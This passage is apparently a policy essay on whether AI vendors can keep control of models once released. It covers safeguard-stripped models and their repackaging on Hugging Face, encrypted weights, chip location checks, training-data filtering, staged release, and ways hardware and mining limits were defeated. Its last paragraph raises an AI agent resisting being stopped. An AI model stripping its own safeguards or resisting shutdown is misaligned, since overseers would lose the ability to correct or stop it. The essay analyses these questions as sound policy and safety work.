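Owners returned most Galaxy Note 7 phones because they feared a fire and were offered a refund, but people who had downloaded VibeVoice had no such reason to delete it. Anyone who used it to imitate a stranger's voice would harm the stranger, not themselves.

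### What a hosting site can still do

Removing a model from a major hosting site makes it harder to find but does not destroy it. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to many casual misusers, though determined ones can still get a copy elsewhere. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, similarly told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that this is different from offering the modified model to everyone.

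Hugging Face bans models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model without safeguards may not have been designed for either. In early October 2026 the site took down an altered model whose name advertised it for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found that other models with similar descriptions were still available in November, including some from the same developer. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed only that one.

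Copies make removal less effective. 10a Labs, a security company, found that other people had repackaged each altered model an average of 2.4 times, usually in a compressed form that runs on an ordinary computer. Suppose that a site finds and removes each copy with probability p, independently of the others. If there are n copies, then:

chance that at least one copy stays up = 1 − pⁿ

If p, the chance that a given copy is removed, is 90%, the chance that at least one copy survives is 27% for three copies and 65% for ten. The true chance could be lower because removals are not independent. A site that searches for a model's name may find most of the copies at once. But the formula also ignores copies on users' own disks, and anyone who has one can post the model again.

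The number of copies per model also varied widely around the average of 2.4. One producer's 192 models had about 1,800 repackaged copies, or more than nine each on average, so many other models must have had few or none. Removal may therefore work quite well for obscure models but badly for popular ones, which usually matter more.

A site could achieve more by acting against the accounts that make the copies. Over a thousand accounts had published altered models, but only three had made 52% of the repackaged copies. After 10a Labs collected its data, one of the three accounts disappeared from Hugging Face, along with the 936 copies it had posted. According to 10a Labs, other people's copies of the same models remain available. New accounts could also start making copies, so removing an account may not have a lasting effect.

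### How many models have lost their safeguards

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having no safeguards, according to Stokel-Walker. Earlier studies of the site had counted more, including 11,598 in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use such models. Each source counted something different, as the table shows.

| Source | Data up to | What it counted | Number |
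|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | About March 2025 | Altered models among more than 700,000 language models | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Pages for text-generating models that matched a list of search terms | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Pages published since January 2024, including repackaged copies | 12,360 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with one of three labels | More than 6,500 |

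These numbers do not show a rise followed by a fall. About two-thirds of 10a Labs' total, or 8,164 pages, were repackaged copies, and only 3,471 were original altered models. Some of the pages may not belong in the counts. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which could pick up models made for writing fiction. 10a Labs used an AI model to sort its search results and did not have people check the sorting. A label also does not prove that the alteration worked, and Sokhansanj found that some altered models still refused some requests.

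10a Labs' figures are good evidence that people are altering more models, because 10a Labs counted them the same way throughout. In the 22 months before November 2025, people published about 89 original altered models a month. Over the next four and a half months, after altering models had become much easier, they published about 338 a month. Evasi0n had a similar effect on iPhones, though it increased the number of people using altered devices, while 10a Labs counted only the altered models that people published.

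Altered models are rare on Hugging Face. Sokhansanj's 8,608 pages made up about 0.4% of the more than 2 million models on the site. Nobody appears to have published a reliable figure for altered models' share of downloads. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads of altered models, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports an average of 15,461 downloads for each of its 11,598 models, or about 179 million in total. This is more than four times Sokhansanj's total, even though the data seem to be several months older. The two studies evidently include different popular models, and a few of those can account for most of the downloads.

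### Why files and downloads are not users

Sokhansanj warns that Hugging Face does not publish how many different people download a model. A student who downloads the same model to a laptop, a desktop and a rented server counts as three downloads, while a company that downloads it once for 500 employees counts as one. Automated systems can add many more, because a program may download the weights again each time it starts on a new machine. Hugging Face also had no download figures for nearly a tenth of the altered models, and it cannot count copies that people pass on by other means.

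A downloaded model contacts nobody when it runs, so nobody can count the copies still in use. Jailbroken iPhones were easier to count because each phone identified itself when it opened the Cydia store. The number of altered models is an even worse guide to the number of users, since a thousand variants could have a few hundred users in total while one popular variant had a million.

Software built on altered models is somewhat better evidence of real use. 10a Labs found 1,643 such programs on GitHub and judged 411, or 25%, to be explicitly malicious. The rest could serve good or bad purposes, and the largest group were general chatbots. However, the programs averaged only about seven stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, so many probably have very small audiences.

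Even so, the number of users may be growing. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that such models had recently become more accessible and popular. Some people use them for harmless reasons. A developer who works on removing safeguards told Stokel-Walker that doing so merely "turns a model into an answering machine". The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention needed Anthropic's help to fix refusals that it could have removed itself from a downloaded model.

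The total number of users matters less for judging the danger of altered models than of jailbroken phones. A million people who use an altered model to write crude jokes may do less harm than one person who uses it to attack a hospital's computers. No published count separates these two kinds of use.

### Why people want their own copy

Lee (2026), in *Here's how anyone can easily use private, open weight models*, argues that people should not trust OpenAI or Anthropic with their data and do not need either company. A clinic that runs a model on its own computer can summarise patients' notes without sending them to anyone. No vendor sees the clinic's requests, which is also why a fraudster who runs a model this way escapes detection. Lee also says that readers do not need an expensive computer, and shows an open-weight model running on another company's website. Someone who uses a model that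 way has to trust that company instead.

Researchers who download a model's weights have a model that changes only when they change it. They can also study the weights, which few vendors of hosted models allow. Casper and colleagues report that the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the best then available. Bengio and colleagues add that open weights help people who could never afford to train a large model, for example by letting them adapt one to a minority language.

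Downloading a model's weights is the easiest way to become independent of the vendor's decisions. Users of Fable 5 and GPT-4o could not have lost those models as they did if they had kept the weights on their own disks. Activists have good reason to avoid the sudden loss of service that Starlink's users suffered in Myanmar and Ukraine. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, exaggerates by calling such models the one thing that lets activists fight authoritarianism, since activists fought it long before these models existed.

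Owners also take on work that a vendor would otherwise do. They have to learn about a fault, find a corrected version and install it. Many owners of phones, cars and agent software have failed to do even the last step. An activist might also choose a copy altered by a stranger, with no easy way to know what else the stranger had changed. Casper and colleagues warn that when a model passes through many people's hands, each person could add harmful behaviour.

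Bengio and colleagues think the benefits of publishing a model's weights may outweigh the added risk when the model is not capable enough to be dangerous. That seems right for most models published so far, and the disagreement is mainly about the most capable ones. A clinic can summarise its notes with a much weaker model, so it would lose little if vendors kept their most dangerous models on their own servers. Safety researchers and activists could lose more, because they may need a model as good as those of the companies or governments they are up against.

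### Whether an old copy stops mattering

People lose interest in old models. The copy of WizardLM-2 had about 0.3% as many monthly downloads as gpt-oss-120b, although the two also differ in size and fame. This loss of interest might reassure vendors about copies they cannot withdraw, but new open-weight models replace the old ones and have been catching up with the best closed models, whose vendors keep the weights private.

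The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025) put the gap between open-weight and closed models at less than a year. Casper and colleagues cite estimates of 6 to 12 months. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* used benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis to calculate that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. These estimates rely on different tests, so part of the change may come from the method. They also describe general ability, and a model can match its rivals at mathematics but be well behind them at finding software flaws.

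The gap between closed and open-weight models limits how long a vendor can keep an ability out of reach by controlling its own hosted model. If open-weight models are three months behind, an ability that first appears in a closed model in June will be available for anyone to download by about September. A vendor that withdraws its model in July delays misuse by two months at most, unless open-weight vendors also hold back. That delay can still help if companies use it to repair the software that the model could be used to attack.

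Most people, however, cannot run the best open-weight model at home because it needs far more computing power than a laptop has. 10a Labs found that 41% of the altered models it counted had between 3 and 8 billion weights, small enough for consumer hardware. These models are much less capable than the leading ones, so the typical user of a model without safeguards is probably more than three months behind. Criminal groups and governments, the users a vendor would most want to stop, could rent enough computers to run the largest models.

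An old copy also keeps every ability it had at release, and how dangerous those abilities remain depends on whether the rest of the world changes. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, in September 2026 and found that it could write working attacks on known flaws in web browsers in 12% of attempts. Such attacks work on fewer devices as people update their browsers, so this danger should shrink with time, except for devices that nobody updates. A copy of VibeVoice, however, will be just as able to imitate someone's voice in ten years, and banks and families will be safer only if they stop trusting voices on the telephone.

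Better models could make an old copy irrelevant without reducing the danger, because a criminal would use the newer model. Bengio and colleagues therefore discuss judging each release by its marginal risk, meaning how much danger it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. This is a fair test of a single release, since a vendor can do little harm by publishing something worse than what people already have, but they warn that many small increases can add up. If ten successive releases each raised the risk of some kind of attack by 5%, the total risk would rise by 63%, though each vendor could truthfully say that its own model had made little difference. Vendors could agree to reverse the increase if the models were hosted, but if users had downloaded the weights, vendors could only agree not to add to it.

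## Attempts to keep control of a model on someone else's machine

A vendor can let a model run on a customer's machine without giving up all control of it. The vendor can tie the model to software it already updates, keep the weights encrypted, or rely on limits in the chips that run the model. If it plans to publish the weights, it can still decide beforehand what knowledge the model will contain and who will get it first. The table shows how much control each approach leaves the vendor over copies already in use.

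| Approach | Can the vendor change a copy? | Can it stop a copy? | What can it know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model updated with a device | Yes, if the device accepts updates | Usually, by the same route | Whatever the device reports |
| Encrypted weights in protected hardware | Yes, by supplying a new version and letting the old key expire | Yes, if the key expires | Which machines have asked for a key |
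| Location checks on chips | No | No | Nothing, though the chip's maker or a government may learn where the chip is |
| Filtered training data or staged release | Not once the weights are public | Not once the weights are public | Very little |

### Models that come with the device

Many phones, browsers and operating systems now come with a small AI model that runs on the device. Google's Chrome browser can download one called Gemini Nano, and Apple includes another in Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. The vendor delivers and replaces these models over the internet, like the rest of its software. Android apps can share the system's copy of Gemini Nano, so when Google replaces that copy, it changes the model for every app that uses it.

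Owners can turn Apple Intelligence off, but this is not an escape because they lose its features. To keep an old model running, they would have to delay updates to the whole operating system or keep the device offline, and either way they would miss security fixes.

A determined user might instead copy the model out of the device and run it elsewhere. Zhichuang Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, studied how well apps guard against this. They examined 46,753 Android apps and found 1,468 that used machine learning. Of these, 41% did not protect their models at all, and the researchers could extract models from 66% of the apps that did. If those rates hold for all such apps, the share with a model that someone could copy is:

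0.41 + 0.59 × 0.66 ≈ 0.80

The study covered models inside individual apps, before phones had language models built in, so Apple and Google may protect theirs better. Anyone who wants a small model outside a vendor's control can download an open-weight one, so a leak would do little harm, and control over these models does little to keep dangerous abilities away from people. Control is more useful for correcting ordinary faults, because most owners accept updates without thinking.

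### Weights that stay encrypted

A vendor that wants to put a more valuable model on a customer's machine can send the weights encrypted. The machine needs a processor with a protected area that the rest of the machine's software cannot read. In a step called attestation, the processor sends the vendor's server a signed report showing that the hardware is genuine and is running approved software. The server then sends the key, and the machine decrypts the weights inside the protected area, so the customer can use the model without being able to copy it.

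If the key expires, the arrangement becomes a repeated activation check. The vendor can stop the model by refusing to renew the key, or replace a faulty version by issuing keys only for the corrected one.

The customer has to trust the vendor to keep renewing the key, and has to entrust its private data to software it may not be able to inspect. The Pentagon, which feared that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during military operations, would probably not accept a key that Anthropic could withhold. A permanent key would remove that worry, but it would also remove the vendor's power to stop the model. The vendor has to trust the chip's maker and hope that the customer cannot break into the hardware.

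Intel, AMD and Nvidia all sell processors with this kind of protection. In April 2025 Google announced that businesses would be able to run its closed Gemini models in their own data centres on protected Nvidia hardware. Encrypting a model that anyone may download is more ambitious. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls the idea conceptually promising but notes that nobody has demonstrated it on a model as large as the leading ones.

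The main objection is that the customer has the hardware. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, extracted secrets from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. Both companies design these protections mainly against hostile software and do not promise that they will withstand physical tampering. A customer who owns the processors can tamper with them even if a locked data centre keeps strangers out.

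One successful attack could also undo the protection for everyone. When an owner jailbroke an iPhone, other iPhones stayed locked, but a customer who extracted a model's weights could post them online for anyone to run. Suppose that each of n customers leaks the weights with probability q, independently of the others:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each customer independently has a 1% chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten customers and 87% with 200. Encryption therefore suits a vendor with a few trusted customers much better than one that wants to reach the public.

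### Checking where a chip is

Anyone who downloads a large model's weights still needs powerful chips to run it, so some proposals would control the chips instead. This would give power to the chip's maker or a government, with no direct gain for the model's vendor. In the United States, the main aim is to stop people from smuggling advanced chips into China, rather than to withdraw dangerous models.

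In the leading proposal, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a server receives a chip's reply two milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location, although network delays make the estimate less precise.

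*Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that this method is feasible at a significant cost and would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends that an independent organisation run the servers and that inspectors follow up suspicious results in person.

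The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to CSET figures cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, since a Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet. Voltgrid News adds that an adversary with enough resources might fake a chip's location.

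Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, already has its own location tool, Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool is free and covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia has not announced when the requirement will begin, which chips it will cover or what will happen to a company that refuses. An executive at a firm that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia told Martin that he would gladly adopt the tool if it helped his customers get approval, which gives honest buyers a reason to accept a check that smugglers would want to avoid.

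### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require such checks. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of verifying whether someone has diverted an advanced chip after export. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the department up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement, and would let it choose among several methods, including location signals and "periodic" inspections.

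Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be a surprise. A company that knew when inspectors were coming could move smuggled chips elsewhere, or bring chips back for the day. The criticism is reasonable, though the department could still write a rule requiring surprise visits.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had a different complaint, calling the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests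 for comment. Nvidia later decided to require its own tool, which makes Foster's account more believable.

Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for stricter chip controls for the first time on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). This cleared the way for the Chip Security Act and two other bills to join the annual defence bill, because Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress had not yet voted on the requirement in early December, but it will probably become law because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

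### Nvidia's objection to kill switches

A location check lets a government find a chip but not disable it. In 2025 a US lawmaker proposed going further, with a check built into the chip and restrictions on whether the chip could start up, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*. Nvidia responded that August with a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and listed equipment that relies on the chips, including medical scanners and air-traffic radar.

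Nvidia argues mainly that a switch for disabling a chip is a security risk. Attackers can look for the switch, and if it is part of the hardware, the maker may be unable to fix a flaw in it. Nvidia cited the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s with a built-in way for the government to listen in. The company saw less danger in software that finds or wipes a lost phone, because the owner can turn it off and the vendor can fix it, according to PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025).

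A hardware flaw in a kill switch could let an attacker shut down hospitals' machines, and the vendor might be unable to repair it, just as Microsoft cannot repair the flaw that researchers found in the Xbox One. But a smuggler would turn off any software that the owner is free to turn off. Nvidia's location tool partly avoids this problem, because a neocloud will have to use the tool to buy chips. Nvidia has a commercial reason to oppose strict limits as well as a technical one, because it profits from selling as many chips as possible.

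### The limit on cryptocurrency mining

Some proposals go beyond location and would limit what a chip can do, for example by slowing certain kinds of work. Nvidia tried this in 2021, when people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many video game graphics cards that gamers struggled to find them. The GeForce RTX 3060, launched on 25 February, detected Ethereum mining and ran it at about half speed. Nvidia also offered separate cards for miners, so they still had a permitted way to mine.

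The limit failed within three weeks because of a mistake by Nvidia. In March the company released a test version of its driver, the software that lets a computer use the card, that removed the limit on some systems. Nvidia said it had included code meant for internal use. It withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it, and owners with a copy could keep using it.

Nvidia put a revised limit on the mining speed of most of its new gaming cards from May 2021. By August, a mining program had recovered about 70% of the full speed. In May 2022, a little over 14 months after the first card with a limit launched, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored all of it. The limit became irrelevant that September, when Ethereum stopped using mining.

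This outcome fits the pattern of other escapes. Miners could earn more with every card they unlocked, and once an expert had packaged the method as a program, they only had to install it. The permitted route, buying the special cards, did not help much because the cards were no better value to many miners and could not be resold to gamers.

A limit on AI work would probably be harder to design. Ethereum mining was one well-defined calculation, whereas the calculations that train a dangerous model look much like those that train a harmless one. A chip could more easily limit total computation or the number of chips that can work together, but these limits would also affect legitimate users.

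However, one failure does not prove that every such limit would fail. Nvidia built this one quickly to manage a shortage, and the Xbox One's protections, which Microsoft designed more carefully, held for more than 12 years. Even 14 months could be useful to a government that only needed to delay someone. But nobody knows how much the mining limit slowed miners or how many cards it left for gamers, so it is weak evidence even that delay helps.

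### Removing knowledge before release

A vendor that publishes a model's weights can still influence how people use the model through choices it makes before publication. These choices give the vendor no power over the published copies, so they are not update control.

Users can undo a model's trained refusals because the dangerous knowledge is still in its weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning that knowledge. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on the same amount of text. One model learned from unfiltered text, and the others from text with most of the documents on sensitive biology removed.

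The filter first searched for technical terms common in such documents. The stricter version removed every document containing at least two of these terms, and these documents made up 8.4% of the text in the main stage of training. A milder version used a small AI model to reread the documents flagged in the final stage of training and put the harmless ones back. Running the filter took less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

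The researchers then asked the models multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge related to the sensitive topics. The filtered models knew much less about these topics and did no better than chance on one version of the test. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop.

Next, the researchers tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on scientific papers about the sensitive topics. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of this training, which used about 300 million tokens (words and pieces of words). Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Ordinary training on Wikipedia articles undid the other safeguards in the study but did not restore the missing knowledge to the filtered models.

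O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much. Their attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone able to train a model for 100 steps could probably continue for thousands. They think obtaining good training material, which requires money and expertise, would be harder, but they did not test how much this would slow an attacker.

Filtering also does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance through a web search. Another kind of safeguard helped with this, but no combination of safeguards in the study withstood the strongest attack. The study covered one scientific field and small models well behind the best of their size, so its results may not hold for a leading model. Filtering may also work only for knowledge. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were not consistently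 harder to misuse, perhaps because a model needs no rare facts to be abusive.

Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data would also deny that knowledge to biologists doing legitimate work. The vendor of a hosted model could avoid this by giving trusted users access to a separate collection of the removed documents, but the vendor of an open-weight model cannot treat its users differently in this way. A more recent idea is to confine a dangerous ability to one part of the model and leave that part out of the published weights. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have shown this only at small scale.

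The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* ranks training data selection and audits with full access to the weights as the two most important protections for open-weight models. Such audits let testers find out what a model could do after someone has altered it. The institute calls these ratings its researchers' best guesses, and some of those researchers worked on *Deep Ignorance*, so the ranking is not independent support for that paper.

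### Releasing a model in stages

A vendor can also approach publication gradually. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues described how to do this in a framework that the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. They advise vendors to judge a model by what a well-funded group could make it do after further training, not by how it behaves at release. They would also treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because the vendor can't intervene after releasing it.

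The framework sorts models into three zones. A vendor may publish a green-zone model in full if the risk would remain acceptable even if someone removed the safeguards. The vendor should restrict a yellow-zone model or release it in stages, and should suspend the release of a red-zone model until it has reassessed the danger.

In a staged release, the vendor might first let vetted researchers test the model, then offer it to the public as a hosted service, and publish the weights last. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It gave selected security companies access first because the model could be used for both attack and defence. It then widened access, and released the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.AI helped write the framework that presents this release as a good example.

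During the early stages of the release, Z.AI had the same powers as the vendor of any hosted model and could still cancel. It lost these powers when it published the weights, whereas a vendor that releases a software update in stages can still send a correction after the last stage. If Z.AI considered the model's ability to attack browsers too dangerous, it had to act before publication. The UK AI Security Institute points out that a vendor can still offer a safer replacement to make the old version obsolete sooner.

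The early stages also give browser makers and others time to fix flaws before everyone has the weights. But a vendor that waits may lose customers to a rival that does not. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that vendors should publish weights only when they can show that the risks are manageable, and notes that no common standard exists for deciding this. One company can therefore withhold a model as too dangerous while another publishes a similar one with hardly any testing.

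## Whether the record of devices predicts the record of AI

Companies deciding whether to publish a model's weights have little AI history to learn from, because few people had used a large language model before late 2022. The history of phones, trucks and satellite terminals is longer, but it helps only if AI models resemble those products in the ways that determined who kept control.

### The argument and its predictions

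The case for relying on the history of devices has four premises:

1. A vendor's control lasts as long as the product keeps needing something that only the vendor supplies.
2. Where a product needs nothing more from its vendor, the escape rate depends on what users gain by escaping, how easy it is and what they lose.
3. A small escape rate is tolerable if all users would cause about the same amount of harm.
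4. Hosted models resemble tethered products, downloaded models resemble products with no tether, and agents are a mixture.

Together they lead to a different prediction for each kind of AI.

| Kind of AI | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted models | Vendors can change or withdraw them within hours for nearly everyone, and users who object will move to a rival | Many people still using a hosted model after its vendor withdrew it |
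| Downloaded models | Vendors cannot withdraw them, and users with a strong motive will remove the safeguards | A vendor recalling most copies of a popular model |
| Agents | Each company can stop the part it supplies, and owners will replace that part | A vendor ending an agent's work for good by closing one account |

Two of these predictions fit events so far. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in an evening, while copies of WizardLM-2 were still online two years after Microsoft deleted it. This support is weak because anyone making the argument now already knows how those cases turned out. The next attempt by a vendor to withdraw a popular open-weight model will be a fairer test.

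The premises suggest who will escape the safeguards on downloaded models, though they do not give an escape rate. Escaping takes little skill because other people have already published altered versions, and users lose no online service by doing it, so the remaining factor is motive. Someone who wants a model to summarise reports gains nothing from an altered version, while someone whose requests the safeguards block gains a lot. The people vendors most want to stop are therefore likely to escape the safeguards, even though most users will probably leave them in place.

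### When a rival offers the same thing

SpaceX could cripple Russia's Starlink-guided drones because Russia had no comparable network. AI vendors have many rivals, so users rarely need something that only one vendor supplies.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. For each open-weight model, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high on the same index. The gap was 64 days when the weights of the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 4 November 2026. By December it had grown to three months because no better open-weight model had followed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so rivals may need longer to catch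 up than he measured.

The delay seems to be longer for attacks on computer systems. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave 6 to 7 months for a newer model, GLM-5.3. The two organisations used different tests, so the higher figure does not show that the delay had grown again.

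A substitute may also have weaker safeguards than the model it replaces. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, tasks in hacking and potentially dangerous biology, and that the model refused none of them. A user whom Anthropic turned away could therefore switch to a slightly less capable model that refused less.

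A vendor's decision to withhold or withdraw a model still matters, because a rival's model does not bring back the withdrawn one and usually arrives months later. AISI likewise treats that gap as time for defenders to prepare. *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, from the security newsletter Risky Business, goes too far in arguing that it no longer mattered much whether Anthropic withheld its most capable model.

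Defenders can lose much of the benefit of those months if repairs reach users slowly. Epoch AI also reported that the developers of the Firefox browser had published security fixes before sending them to users, and that GLM-5.3 turned these fixes into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

The premise about control therefore holds for a hosted model, but not for abilities that rivals can also supply. AISI cautions that its results do not show whether open-weight models will soon match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. If open-weight models do not catch up soon, a vendor's decision to withhold such a model could matter for longer.

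### What public cases leave out

Much of the evidence about escape comes from cases that became public. Published escape rates are too low because they miss cases such as a farmer who unlocks a tractor and tells nobody. Successful controls are also underreported, since a lock that nobody defeats gives journalists little to write about, and this makes vendors' control look weaker than it is. These two biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

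Missing data is a serious problem for predicting a rate. It matters less for a claim about what raises or lowers the rate, because a comparison can hold even when a lot of data is missing. Symantec found jailbreaks on 0.32% of the Apple devices that people managed themselves and 0.01% of those that companies managed. If it had missed three-quarters of the jailbroken company-managed devices and none of the jailbroken self-managed ones, the true company rate would be 0.04%, and the self-managed rate would still be eight times as high.

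Such comparisons support the view that escape depends on how much users want it, how easy it is and what the penalty is, but they do not justify applying the iPhone's escape rate to AI models. Hidden users are probably a bigger problem for AI than for devices, because people with the most to hide have the most reason to use a downloaded model.

### How much harm remains

An escape rate counts users or products, but safety depends on how much harm they do. To calculate the harm that remains under a control, divide the users into groups. For each group, take the harm it would cause without the control and multiply it by the share of that harm that escapes the control. Then add up the results:

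remaining harm = sum over all groups of (original harm × share that escapes)

Suppose that a model's million users would together cause 100 units of harm. A new safeguard works perfectly on everyone except the 1% who escape it. If all users would cause equal harm, the 990,000 who stay account for 99 units and the 10,000 who escape account for one:

remaining harm = (99 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1

The safeguard has removed 99% of the harm. Now suppose that the 10,000 who escape would have caused all of it:

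remaining harm = (0 × 0) + (100 × 1) = 100

The escape rate is still 1%, but the safeguard has achieved nothing.

Harm from accidents is spread more evenly across users. Any user of GPT-4o could have received the flattering answers of April 2025, although some people were more vulnerable to them than others. A vendor that corrects such a fault for 99% of users has probably removed most of the harm. The diesel trucks fall between even and concentrated harm, since the newest models were just over a third of the altered trucks but caused about three-quarters of the extra nitrogen oxides.

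Vendor control probably leaves much of the harm from deliberate misuse in place, because the people who intend harm are the ones with a reason to escape it. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Someone who uses an image model to draw birthday cards has no reason to look for a modified version, so a low escape rate among all users would be a poor measure of this harm.

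There appears to be no reliable published figure for the share of AI users who intend serious harm, and how much harm they could do depends on more than intent. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that vendors describe the attackers they are worried about before they test a model. The description would cover technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment and other infrastructure, money, and time. A finding of no danger from a novice working alone for a weekend may not apply to a funded team with a year to spend.

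The same list suggests how to reduce harm even if a few hostile users cause most of it. These users need more than a model, so other people can obstruct them even when the vendor cannot. For example, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, recommends stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Screening would not lower the share of hostile users who escape a model's safeguards, but it would reduce the harm they could do afterwards. If it halved that harm, the remaining harm in the second example would fall from 100 units to 50.

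Barriers outside the model work better against some dangers than others. A biological attack needs physical materials that a supplier can refuse to sell, whereas an attack on a computer system may need only a network connection. Zhang points out that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to stop every attempt. Outside barriers also do less against governments, whose weapons programmes already have money, staff and laboratories. In February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

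### One altered copy for everyone

Someone who removes a model's safeguards can publish the modified model, so others don't have to repeat the work. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources like the vendor's. They warn that a professional team could do the difficult work once and release a version that ordinary users can run. A vendor that assessed only what ordinary users could do by themselves would miss this risk.

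Phones and trucks are a partial precedent for AI, because a few experts also supplied the tools for altering them. But each owner still had to alter their own phone or truck, and Apple could use its next update to fix the flaw that the phone tools exploited. Many owners eventually installed that update because they wanted the new features. Nobody can repair an altered model with an update, and its users lose nothing by keeping it.

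Copying a model is almost free, but running it takes computing power, which might limit the damage. That limit seems to be weakening. In AISI's simulated attacks on a company network, a run cost roughly $85 with either of two closed Anthropic models. At advertised prices, a run of the same length would have cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models, though V4-Pro did not get as far. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware trailed the best models by a year or less. Someone with an ordinary gaming computer may therefore have to wait only about a year for a given ability.

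Unlimited copying is consistent with the claim that escape depends on motive, ease and penalty. It makes escape about equally easy for everyone, so motive matters more. This is bad for safety, because when escape depends mainly on motive, most of the deliberate harm can still occur even if very few users escape.

### When the product resists being stopped

Unlike any phone so far, an AI agent might resist being stopped, even if nobody planned for it to do so. Volkswagen's diesel cars cheated on emissions tests, but, as Perez observes, the company's managers and engineers were responsible for the scheme.

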